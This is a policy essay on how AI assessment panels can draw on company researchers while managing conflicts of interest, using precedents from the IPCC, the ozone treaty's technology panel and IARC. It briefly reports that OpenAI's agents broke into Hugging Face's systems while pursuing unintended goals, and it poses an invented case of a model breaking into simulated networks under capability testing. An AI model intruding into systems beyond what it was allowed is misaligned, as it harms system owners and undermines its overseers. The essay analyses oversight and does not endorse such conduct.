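The IPCC has since given a more senior role to an oil company employee, Mustafa Babiker, an economist who has worked for Saudi Aramco for almost two decades. In August 2025, it made him a coordinating lead author of its next major assessment (Mathiesen, 2025, *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*). He was one of three people proposed to lead his chapter and had also led a chapter in the previous assessment, according to a POLITICO passage reposted in *IPCC Proposes Including 18-Year Veteran Of Saudi Aramco As Climate Report Author* (hatrack, 2025).

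The policy gives the public no way to learn how the IPCC judged Babiker's job. If the bureau found no conflict, or asked him to step out of some discussions, it can keep that confidential. The IPCC must explain its decision publicly only if it uses the exception for unique contributions.

The IPCC is much more open about its reviewers. For a report on short-lived climate pollutants due in 2027, for example, it invited experts worldwide to register and comment on the first draft. It publishes review comments with the authors' replies, so outsiders can see what an oil company's reviewer asked for and whether the authors agreed. But they can't see what an oil company's author said in a chapter meeting, even though authors have far more power over the text than reviewers do.

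### Ozone: engineers who know the substitutes

The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel answers more practical questions than the IPCC does. Governments want to know whether a refrigerator can run on a different gas, what the change would cost and how soon factories could make it. CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, were used in refrigerators, foams, aerosol cans and cleaning solvents, and each use needed its own replacement. People who built compressors or cleaned circuit boards were more likely than atmospheric chemists to know whether a substitute would catch fire or corrode the parts.

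The panel has about 20 members, as does each of the technical committees beneath it, which divide the work by subject. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, the committees write their reports by consensus and must reflect minority views. The panel forwards each report to governments and may add comments, but it can change the report only to make editorial or factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs have accepted. An engineer on a committee can therefore have real influence over what governments read.

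Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from an employer. They declare their interests every year and must report any important change within 30 days. If a member and the co-chairs can't resolve the member's conflict of interest, three-quarters of the panel can vote to exclude the member from a defined area of work. The excluded member may still answer colleagues' questions about that area but has no say in the decision.

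The rules also let a member refuse to disclose an interest or activity if disclosure would reveal confidential industrial information. But the member has to declare the refusal, and then can't take part in any discussion or decision on related topics.

Mary Koban, for example, is a member of the refrigeration committee. Her published *Disclosure of interest* states that she develops new refrigerants for The Chemours Company and writes guidelines on handling them safely. The committee would want her for that work, but it also gives her a conflict of interest, because Chemours could gain if governments learn that its product is a good replacement. Readers of the committee's report can look up her job and take it into account.

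Declarations of interest still need checking when they are public. On the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* page, one member's declaration still contains the template's instruction to "describe your activity". Ashley Woodcock, a co-chair of the panel, declares a proprietary interest in something the panel will consider, then states that neither of his two companies has one. He probably left out the word "no". These are small slips, but readers could not have spotted them if the forms had been confidential.

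Production of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by 98% under the treaty, according to *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, by the Geneva foundation GESDA. It is hard to say how much of this is due to having industry engineers on the panel, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. GESDA partly credits the success to the relative simplicity of the problem, which had clear stakes, accessible substitutes and few stakeholders.

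The present disclosure rules don't explain much of the treaty's success either. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments adopted the current terms of reference in 2012, after the 2010 deadline for developing countries to phase out CFCs. The treaty also worked more slowly where users disliked the substitutes. Rich countries were supposed to give up the soil fumigant methyl bromide by 2005, but for years afterwards they obtained exemptions for crops such as strawberries. Expert advice from industry seems to have been most useful when companies had an alternative to sell or use.

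### Cancer: specialists who can't decide

IARC brings scientists together in Lyon to judge how strong the evidence is that a substance or other agent can cause cancer. It chooses working group members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but these requirements can clash. Cogliano, Baan and colleagues at IARC explained in *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (2004) that companies sponsor many of the relevant studies, so some of the people who know a substance best have taken money from its makers. IARC had created the role of invited specialist to draw on such people's knowledge without giving them a say in the conclusion.

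Under the current rules (IARC, 2019), an invited specialist is someone with critical knowledge and a conflict of interest serious enough to bar them from the evaluation. They can join the discussions and help write the section on exposure, which covers how industry makes and uses a substance and how people come into contact with it. They can't chair a meeting or write about cancer data.

Keeping exposure separate from cancer data is sensible, because company staff are likely to know a lot about how their company uses a substance. But the separation is imperfect, because the exposure section also reviews how well the main cancer studies measured exposure, and harsh criticism there could lead to an inconvenient study being given less weight. IARC presumably keeps invited specialists away from that part, since they are not allowed to interpret cancer data.

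IARC also has a rule that would have helped in the dispute over Teske. Someone who had no part in a study must write or review its summary, and someone who had no part in it must lead the discussion. The rule lets experts stay on a working group that reviews their own papers.

In May 2011, IARC assessed the radio waves that mobile phones emit and classified them as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (IARC, 2018). Niels Kuster attended as an invited specialist. According to IARC's *Non-ionizing radiation, part 2* (2013), he directed a non-profit foundation in Zurich that measured exposure for industry and governments. He was also president and a shareholder of a holding company whose businesses sold measuring equipment. The working group could draw on his knowledge of how to measure exposure, but he did not vote on the classification.

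It isn't obvious which verdict would have benefited Kuster. Phone companies funded projects at his foundation, but a firm that sells measuring equipment might get more business if people worry about radiation. An advantage of the invited specialist role is that IARC doesn't have to work out which verdict a conflict of interest favors.

An assessment can still lose expertise when it offers an expert the lesser role of invited specialist, because some experts refuse it. Microwave News' *IARC Drops Anders Ahlbom from RF–Cancer Panel* (2011) reported that IARC removed Ahlbom, of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, from the working group just before the meeting. IARC had learned that he was a director of his brother's consulting firm, which helped clients on telecoms issues. He had not declared this, according to Microwave News' *Lerchl's Unattainable Prize*. IARC offered to let him attend as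 an invited specialist instead, but he declined.

Some full members had industry ties. One owned less than €5,000 of shares in the Australian phone company Telstra. Another had received more than €100,000 in research support, ending in 2009, from a French foundation that got half its budget from industry. IARC let both members vote and disclosed their ties in the published volume.

IARC's disclosure of Kuster's ties was less informative. He properly declared them on the first day of the meeting, giving IARC a list of his foundation's funders that included Motorola, Nokia, Samsung and many others. *Lancet Oncology*, which announced the verdict, left out the list and later issued a correction, according to Microwave News' *COI Statement for IARC's RF Review Updated*. IARC's own volume mentions work for "industry" but names no phone companies.

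An expert with a conflict of interest who attends a meeting can also pass messages for outside organisations. Slides from OEHHA, California's agency for assessing environmental health hazards, describe organisations that send staff to Lyon to monitor a meeting and communicate through an observer or invited specialist. IARC forbids lobbying and asks participants to report any attempt, but it can't monitor every private conversation.

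IARC doesn't use invited specialists at every meeting. *Preliminary List of Participants* (2025) lists none for the March 2026 meeting, and *Preliminary List of Participants* (2026) lists none for the June meeting on phthalates, chemicals that make plastics softer. The June list includes employees of ExxonMobil Biomedical Sciences and Evonik as observers. Observers have less say than invited specialists. Under IARC's guidelines, they can't write any of the text and can speak only if the chair invites them to.

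The American Chemistry Council, a trade association of chemical companies, has complained that IARC "relegates" experts from outside academia and research institutes to observer status. This is not quite accurate, because the June working group includes scientists from Luxembourg's Health Directorate and a Californian environmental agency. The council also objects that IARC seems to assume these experts have conflicts of interest. That would be unfair to many of them, but it is a reasonable assumption about someone who works for a plasticiser maker and attends a meeting on plasticisers.

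### Which conditions carry over to AI?

IARC can do without industry members partly because its working groups rely on public evidence. For some products, such as pesticides and drugs, IARC lets companies release unpublished studies. The working group considers these studies only if they include enough information to check their quality and whether the company reported its results selectively. The members then have the same data as the company's own scientists. An AI panel without company researchers would lack more of the evidence, since developers keep so much of it private.

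But secrecy also makes company members less useful. Suppose a developer's employee spends most of the week on an unreleased model and can't tell the panel what the work involves. Under the ozone panel's rule on commercial secrets, the employee would have to sit out every related discussion, which might be most of the agenda on a panel about frontier AI.

Companies are also less able to check each other's claims in AI than in refrigerants. A refrigerant maker can buy a rival's product, test it and tell the committee if the rival's engineer has exaggerated. AI developers can do this with models already on sale, but not with those a rival is using only internally. GESDA suggests that a limited number of stakeholders may have made the ozone treaty easier to agree on. On an AI panel, however, the small number of frontier developers would leave fewer people able to contradict a company's expert.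 Drug committees offer some reason to want a mix of companies, since members with ties to several firms showed no detectable bias in their votes.

A company's stake in an assessment depends on the question. The ozone findings hurt sales of CFCs but created a market for substitutes, so chemical companies had a reason to help the panel find good ones. AI developers are in a similar position when a panel discusses which safeguards are practical, because they can compete to sell safer products. But if the question is whether anyone can safely build more capable models, the answer could threaten their main business, and they have no obvious substitute to sell. They are then more like a phthalate maker whose product IARC is evaluating. The good experience with ozone engineers is therefore a better guide to how company researchers would behave in discussions of safeguards than in discussions of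 whether more capable models can be built safely.

Speed matters too. IARC announces its topics about a year before a meeting and publishes the participants' names and interests about two months before, so that anyone can report a conflict it has missed. The UN panel on AI wrote its entire first report in less time than that notice period. The ozone panel can get a lot of help from retired officials and independent consultants, because someone who understood refrigeration five years ago still knows most of what matters. The knowledge of an AI developer's former staff goes out of date much faster.

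Careful vetting is still possible in a fast-moving field. IARC has to check a new group for every meeting, whereas governments appoint the ozone panel's members for up to four years. Those members renew their declarations annually. The UN and EU panels on AI also have fixed memberships, so most of the checking can happen before a new model or incident makes a report urgent.

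## Which safeguards could let company researchers contribute?

An AI panel can use company researchers' knowledge without letting them write its conclusions, but it needs several safeguards at once. Researchers who are barred from drafting can still leave out information without the panel knowing, and declaring their shares doesn't stop them from blocking a sentence in the report. The most detailed plan for combining safeguards came from Oxford in April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the UN panel.

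### The Oxford proposal

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) divides the work among several bodies and gives each its own rule on company ties.

Under the proposal, an expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write the annual report. Nobody who currently works for a company or a government, or earns significant consultancy fees from one, could be a member. The proposal has no waiting period, so former employees could join as soon as they left.

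The committee would appoint four working groups, on AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and sustainable development. Each would have 15 to 20 outside experts, and up to three in each group could have ties to industry or civil society. The proposal's summary mentions only industry ties, but its detailed text counts both toward the limit. Under that text, a group that already had two experts with civil society ties would have room for only one company researcher.

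Companies would also have an industry council, which would meet at least three times a year and comment on the working draft of the annual report. Morse and colleagues wanted regular meetings because they thought people in industry might then share more of what they know. The council could add footnotes to the report if all its members agreed, and a civil society council would have the same right.

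The unanimity rule would stop a company from using a footnote to defend its own product, since any rival could veto the footnote. The approved footnotes would contain whatever the whole industry wanted to add, such as a more favorable description of its transparency. But readers would at least know that the text came from companies.

The working groups are a weaker part of the design. They would meet every two weeks, decide by consensus, and publish preliminary drafts before consulting the committee. A company researcher could therefore delay a text that journalists and officials would read before any independent body had checked it. Morse and colleagues also wanted each group to include all credible positions on a question. A group could then print an objector's view next to the majority's instead of weakening a finding, but a poor argument could also get into the report if colleagues were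 too polite to say it was poor.

The UN adopted very little of this.

| | Oxford proposal | What the UN adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees on the body that writes the annual report | No | Yes |
| Limit on industry experts | Three per working group | Two members per affiliation, with no limit for industry as a whole |
| Formal channel for companies | An industry council | None, though the panel may consult outside experts informally |
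| Governments' power over the report | They can add dissents, or change the text by a two-thirds vote | None |

In a group of 20, three experts with company ties would hold 15% of the seats, the same share that the six company employees hold on the UN panel. Unlike the three experts, the company employees on the UN panel also help decide the final text.

The Oxford design is stricter on companies but gives governments much more power. Any of the 40 governments on an advisory council could add a dissenting footnote without anyone else's agreement. A company that failed to persuade its rivals on the industry council could therefore ask a friendly government to make the same point.

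The UN panel could adopt part of the proposal without going back to the General Assembly, which already lets it set up working groups. Panel members could agree that company employees will draft background papers in these groups while others write the findings. The employees would still take part in drafting, as the Assembly requires of every member.

### What AI executives proposed in 2023

Some company leaders proposed an international panel before any of the three bodies existed. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) called for a panel run by computer scientists and researchers rather than diplomats. At the time, Mustafa Suleyman led the developer Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. They wanted companies to report to the panel, which would rely on public information where a company didn't give full access.

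In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out design principles for a panel that would pool knowledge from companies, universities, governments and civil society. They wanted its analysis to be "independent of opinion and commercial bias", but did not explain how to keep commercial bias out or say whether a developer's employee could be a member.

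Suleyman and Schmidt thought a panel could avoid conflicts of interest by doing no research of its own and proposing no policies. This would prevent some conflicts, but an employee who summarises other people's research on their employer's model still has a financial interest in what the summary concludes.

Suleyman and colleagues' proposal is more useful on commercial secrets. It called for the panel to protect companies' intellectual property so that every major developer would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. The proposal listed this protection under the heading "Impartial", a view of impartiality that a company might hold. The UN's resolution has no such provision, so a developer that sent the UN panel unpublished test results would have to rely on the members' discretion. But a panel that keeps secrets has to ask readers to accept some findings without seeing the evidence,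 and it may avoid upsetting companies whose cooperation it needs.

### Limits on power over the text

Company researchers can serve only as advisers, much like IARC's invited specialists. They explain, comment and answer questions, while other people write and vote. This prevents an employee from blocking an unwelcome sentence in private. The safeguard fails if the writers know too little to challenge the adviser, because they may write down whatever the adviser tells them. A panel can reduce this risk by asking a former employee or an independent evaluator to check any important point that rests on the adviser's word.

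A cap on the number of company researchers stops them from outvoting everyone else, but it matters much less on a panel that decides by consensus. If a panel of 20 needs a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, to adopt a text, seven members can block it, so three company researchers would have to win over four colleagues. Under consensus, a single company researcher can block the text. A panel with a cap also has to decide whom to count. If the limit covers only current employees, a company can still have allies on the panel among the professors it funds.

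Recusal removes a member from the discussions where their conflict of interest is greatest and lets them contribute to the rest. Members often decide for themselves whether to step out, and those who are sure they are fair may see no reason to. UNEP's *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* (2023), a draft for a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, would give the decision to a committee of 14, including two legal experts. The committee would read everyone's conflict-of-interest forms and discuss doubtful cases with the person concerned. Its members could not judge their own cases. Someone who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to the panel's bureau but would have to comply in the meantime. The appeal would not be fully independent, because six of the committee's members would come from that bureau.

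A large panel loses little through recusal when the subject is one company. If the members from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had recused themselves from the UN panel's brief on OpenAI's accident, 37 people would still have been available to write it. The panel would lose far more through recusal from a report on frontier AI as a whole.

### Checks on members' interests

Published declarations let outsiders compare what members stand to gain with the panel's conclusions. They also discourage people from hiding a tie that a journalist could find. UNEP would ask about more than a member's own income, including any interests of employers, close colleagues and funders that people could see as influencing the member. But like the IPCC, it would keep the declarations confidential.

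Readers need to know what each member worked on, as well as what the disclosure forms say. A reader of the UN panel's report can look up who works for Meta but can't tell whether that person drafted the section on risk or the one on farming. The panel could easily fix this by listing each section's drafters alongside their interests.

A cooling-off period makes people wait between working for a company and serving on a panel. Without one, an employee could resign the day before being appointed, still holding the company's views and perhaps a promise of their old job back. Neither the EU nor Morse and colleagues would impose one.

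Requiring company researchers to sell their shares in the developer would remove their financial interest in it while letting the assessment use their current knowledge. If they instead had to spend a year away from the developer before contributing, their knowledge would become outdated and they could still own the shares.

Barring panel members from working for a developer for a year after they serve might do more good. Members who hope to take such a job next year have a reason to judge the developer leniently now, and the ban would weaken that reason. The panel would lose no knowledge, but it would probably lose some applicants, especially young researchers who expect to move between universities and companies.

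### Records of what companies said

A published log of comments and replies, like the IPCC's, lets readers see whether a company asked for a weaker sentence and whether it got one. Tucker and colleagues asked the UN panel to publish the evidence people submit and its responses to experts' feedback. The Safety Report could publish a log more easily than the panel could, because companies already comment on a draft.

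A public log of comments can make companies less frank. A scientist who would tell a writer in private that a safeguard works badly may not say so in a public comment, and the company's lawyers may rewrite what the scientist submits. Companies could also bypass the log by making their case to writers by telephone. A panel could let companies mark some comments as confidential, but it should still publish who sent each one, which paragraph it concerned and whether the writers changed anything.

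Unlike written comments, recorded hearings let panel members ask follow-up questions. If a witness says that a model passed its safety tests, a panel member can ask how many tests the company ran and whether it stopped testing once it got a result it liked. The recording lets outsiders check what the witness said and makes it riskier to mislead the panel. The EU doesn't require full transcripts of its panel's hearings. They would be more useful to readers than summaries, but they would also encourage companies to send their most polished speaker instead of the person who ran the tests.

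### Written requests and exceptions

A panel can send the same written questions to every developer, so that it can compare the answers and relies less for information on which companies employ its members. The UN panel and the Safety Report can't force companies to reply, but they can list those that don't. This puts some pressure on companies that want to be seen as responsible, but very little on those that don't care.

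If a panel words its questions badly, a company can answer them exactly and still leave out the result that matters. People who have run similar tests can help the panel write better questions without joining it.

Some panels make exceptions for expertise they can't find elsewhere. UNEP's draft and the IPCC's rules contain the same exception for experts who offer a "unique contribution". This prevents a strict rule from leaving a panel with nobody who understands a subject.

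Every developer's employees have unique knowledge of its unreleased models. If access to secrets counts as expertise, the people with the worst conflicts of interest can most easily claim the exception. A panel should therefore ask whether anyone else has the skill, rather than whether anyone else has seen the data, because it can request the data from the company.

The InterAcademy Partnership goes further and judges every conflict case by case. It leaves much of the checking to the national academies that nominate candidates, because they know the people involved. The academies get a short checklist but don't have to return it. The system relies on each academy to be strict about its own nominee, which is difficult when the academy wants that nominee to get the seat.

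### A hypothetical cyberattack case

Suppose a panel has to judge whether a developer's unreleased model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and nobody else has tested it. Panels may well face cases like this. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds.

The rest of the case is invented. The developer has published one result, that the model broke into three of ten simulated company networks. An employee who worked on the tests is willing to help the panel and knows two other facts:

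- In two of the three successes, an engineer gave the model a hint.
- The developer stopped each attempt after two hours. When it later gave the model a full day and no hints, the model broke into seven networks.

The developer doesn't mind if people hear about the hints, but it wants to keep the day-long test secret.

| Arrangement | What the panel probably learns | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|
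| Membership | The hints, and perhaps a general warning that two hours is too short | All the members, including the employee |
| Recusal | The same, if colleagues ask before the employee leaves | The other members |
| Review only | The hints | The writers, after reading the company's comments |
| Exclusion with a written request | Both facts if the developer answers fully, or else that it declined to answer | The members, none of whom works for the developer |

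Review produces the worst result here. The writers state in their draft that the model broke into three networks. The company comments, truthfully, that it had help with two of them, and the writers change the number to one. But a model that can work for a day without help breaks into seven, so the accurate correction makes the report more misleading. A published log wouldn't expose the problem, because it would show only that the company pointed out a real mistake.

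An employee with a seat on the panel could prevent this. They might be free to say that two hours is too short for such a test, since that is general knowledge among people who run them. Or they might keep quiet and then argue for a phrase such as "limited evidence". The panel's accuracy would depend on how candid one person was, and readers would never know how candid that person had been.

Company researchers who are recused from writing about a test involving their employer can still contribute most of their expertise, but they can't decide how the report describes that test. The remaining members of the writing group might describe it wrongly, but they could ask the recused researcher to check the facts in the finished paragraph.

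Only the written request is likely to uncover the day-long test. The employee's contract forbids revealing it, but the company can disclose it. The panel has to ask how long each attempt lasted, what help people gave the model, and what its best result was in any test. If the panel asks only for "your cybersecurity results", it will get the results from the three networks again. The employee is therefore most useful before the panel sends its questions, and could suggest asking about time limits without revealing what the company found.

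If the developer refuses to answer, the panel can report that the developer tested the model for only two hours at a time and would not say whether it had run longer tests. Governments would learn more from that than from a score of three out of ten.

The panel could also ask the developer to let in outside testers, but the panel would need to know what the testers had agreed to examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company engaged METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to assess the model's behaviour. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR made clear that its review would be brief and answer specific questions, not look for every root cause. In the invented case, testers who agreed only to repeat the two-hour attempts would confirm the wrong answer.

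Some developers would rather look powerful than safe. Such a developer might announce the seven networks but not disclose any hints. The panel can't be sure which kind of developer it is dealing with, so it should ask about both the networks and any hints.

### When the expert works for a rival

Now suppose the available expert works for a competitor. They haven't seen the secret test, but they know how long such attacks usually take and have good reason to ask about the time limit. They may also want a harsh verdict, because customers who worry about one company's model may buy another's. The panel can therefore ask them to help write the questions, but should not let them write the verdict or see the developer's confidential replies.

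The direction of a rival's bias is hard to predict. A finding that one model is dangerous might win customers for its competitors, but it might also lead to rules that delay their next models. A panel therefore can't correct for the bias just by assuming that rivals exaggerate the danger.

Definitions of a conflict of interest don't always clearly cover rivalry between companies. UNEP's draft includes anything that could "create an unfair advantage for any person or organization", which would cover an employer that gains when a competitor looks bad. But the form that members fill in is narrower. Like the IPCC's policy, it mentions "a direct and material gain", which an employee on a fixed salary might not expect. The InterAcademy Partnership's checklist is clearer because it covers candidates who hold a position in an organisation that may profit from the panel's conclusions.

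Rivals can also influence which company a panel examines. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why the UN panel had chosen the OpenAI case over other incidents for its first brief. They also objected that the panel treated the break-in mainly as an alignment failure, in which the model pursued goals its developer did not intend, and neglected corporate oversight and liability.

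If they are right, the brief's emphasis was convenient for every developer, including OpenAI. Nothing suggests that company employees were responsible for it, and a simpler explanation is that alignment is one of Bengio's main research interests. But the criticism exposes a gap in recusal rules that apply only to drafting, because by then the panel has chosen its subject and approach. Members with a stake in the outcome should recuse themselves before the panel makes that choice.

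Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Yet the panel is most likely to judge a single company in a brief. The announcement of the OpenAI brief doesn't mention whether OpenAI saw a draft. A company judged in a brief should have a chance to correct the facts, especially when the panel includes its competitors' employees.

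A rule that keeps rivals' employees out of the drafting also needs to limit which companies count as rivals. If the members from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft can't help draft a brief on OpenAI, the same might have to apply to those from Salesforce, which sells AI agents, and Sberbank, which builds its own models. The UN panel could draft a brief on one company without any of its six members who work for companies, and could still ask them questions.

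### Seats for smaller firms

If the largest developers fill most of the industry seats, smaller firms have good reason to complain. Their experience differs from a large developer's, and their interests may too. A large developer might welcome an expensive testing standard that a firm with ten employees couldn't afford.

Morse and colleagues' industry council would include large developers, smaller firms, companies that build AI products for particular uses, and companies that only use AI. The unanimity rule would keep the largest firms from speaking for the smaller ones in a footnote, but it would also let the largest firms veto any footnote the smaller ones wanted.

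The UN's cap on members with the same affiliation does little to protect smaller firms. Large companies can also support unpaid work more easily. Google can spare a scientist for regular meetings, while a small firm that sends one might lose a tenth of its staff for the day. The UN General Assembly encourages donors to fund travel for participants from developing countries, but this funding doesn't cover lost working time. Written comments would take less of small firms' time.

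A panel shouldn't expect smaller firms to replace developers' knowledge. In the cyberattack case, a small software company couldn't tell the panel how the unreleased model performs, but it could say how long a firm without a security team would take to notice a break-in, which matters just as much to how serious an attack would be.

Smaller firms are not always independent of the large ones. Many build their products on a developer's model, and the developer can raise the price or cut off access. A council with five developers and five of their customers might look balanced even if the customers were afraid to contradict the developers. Each firm should therefore declare which developers it buys from.
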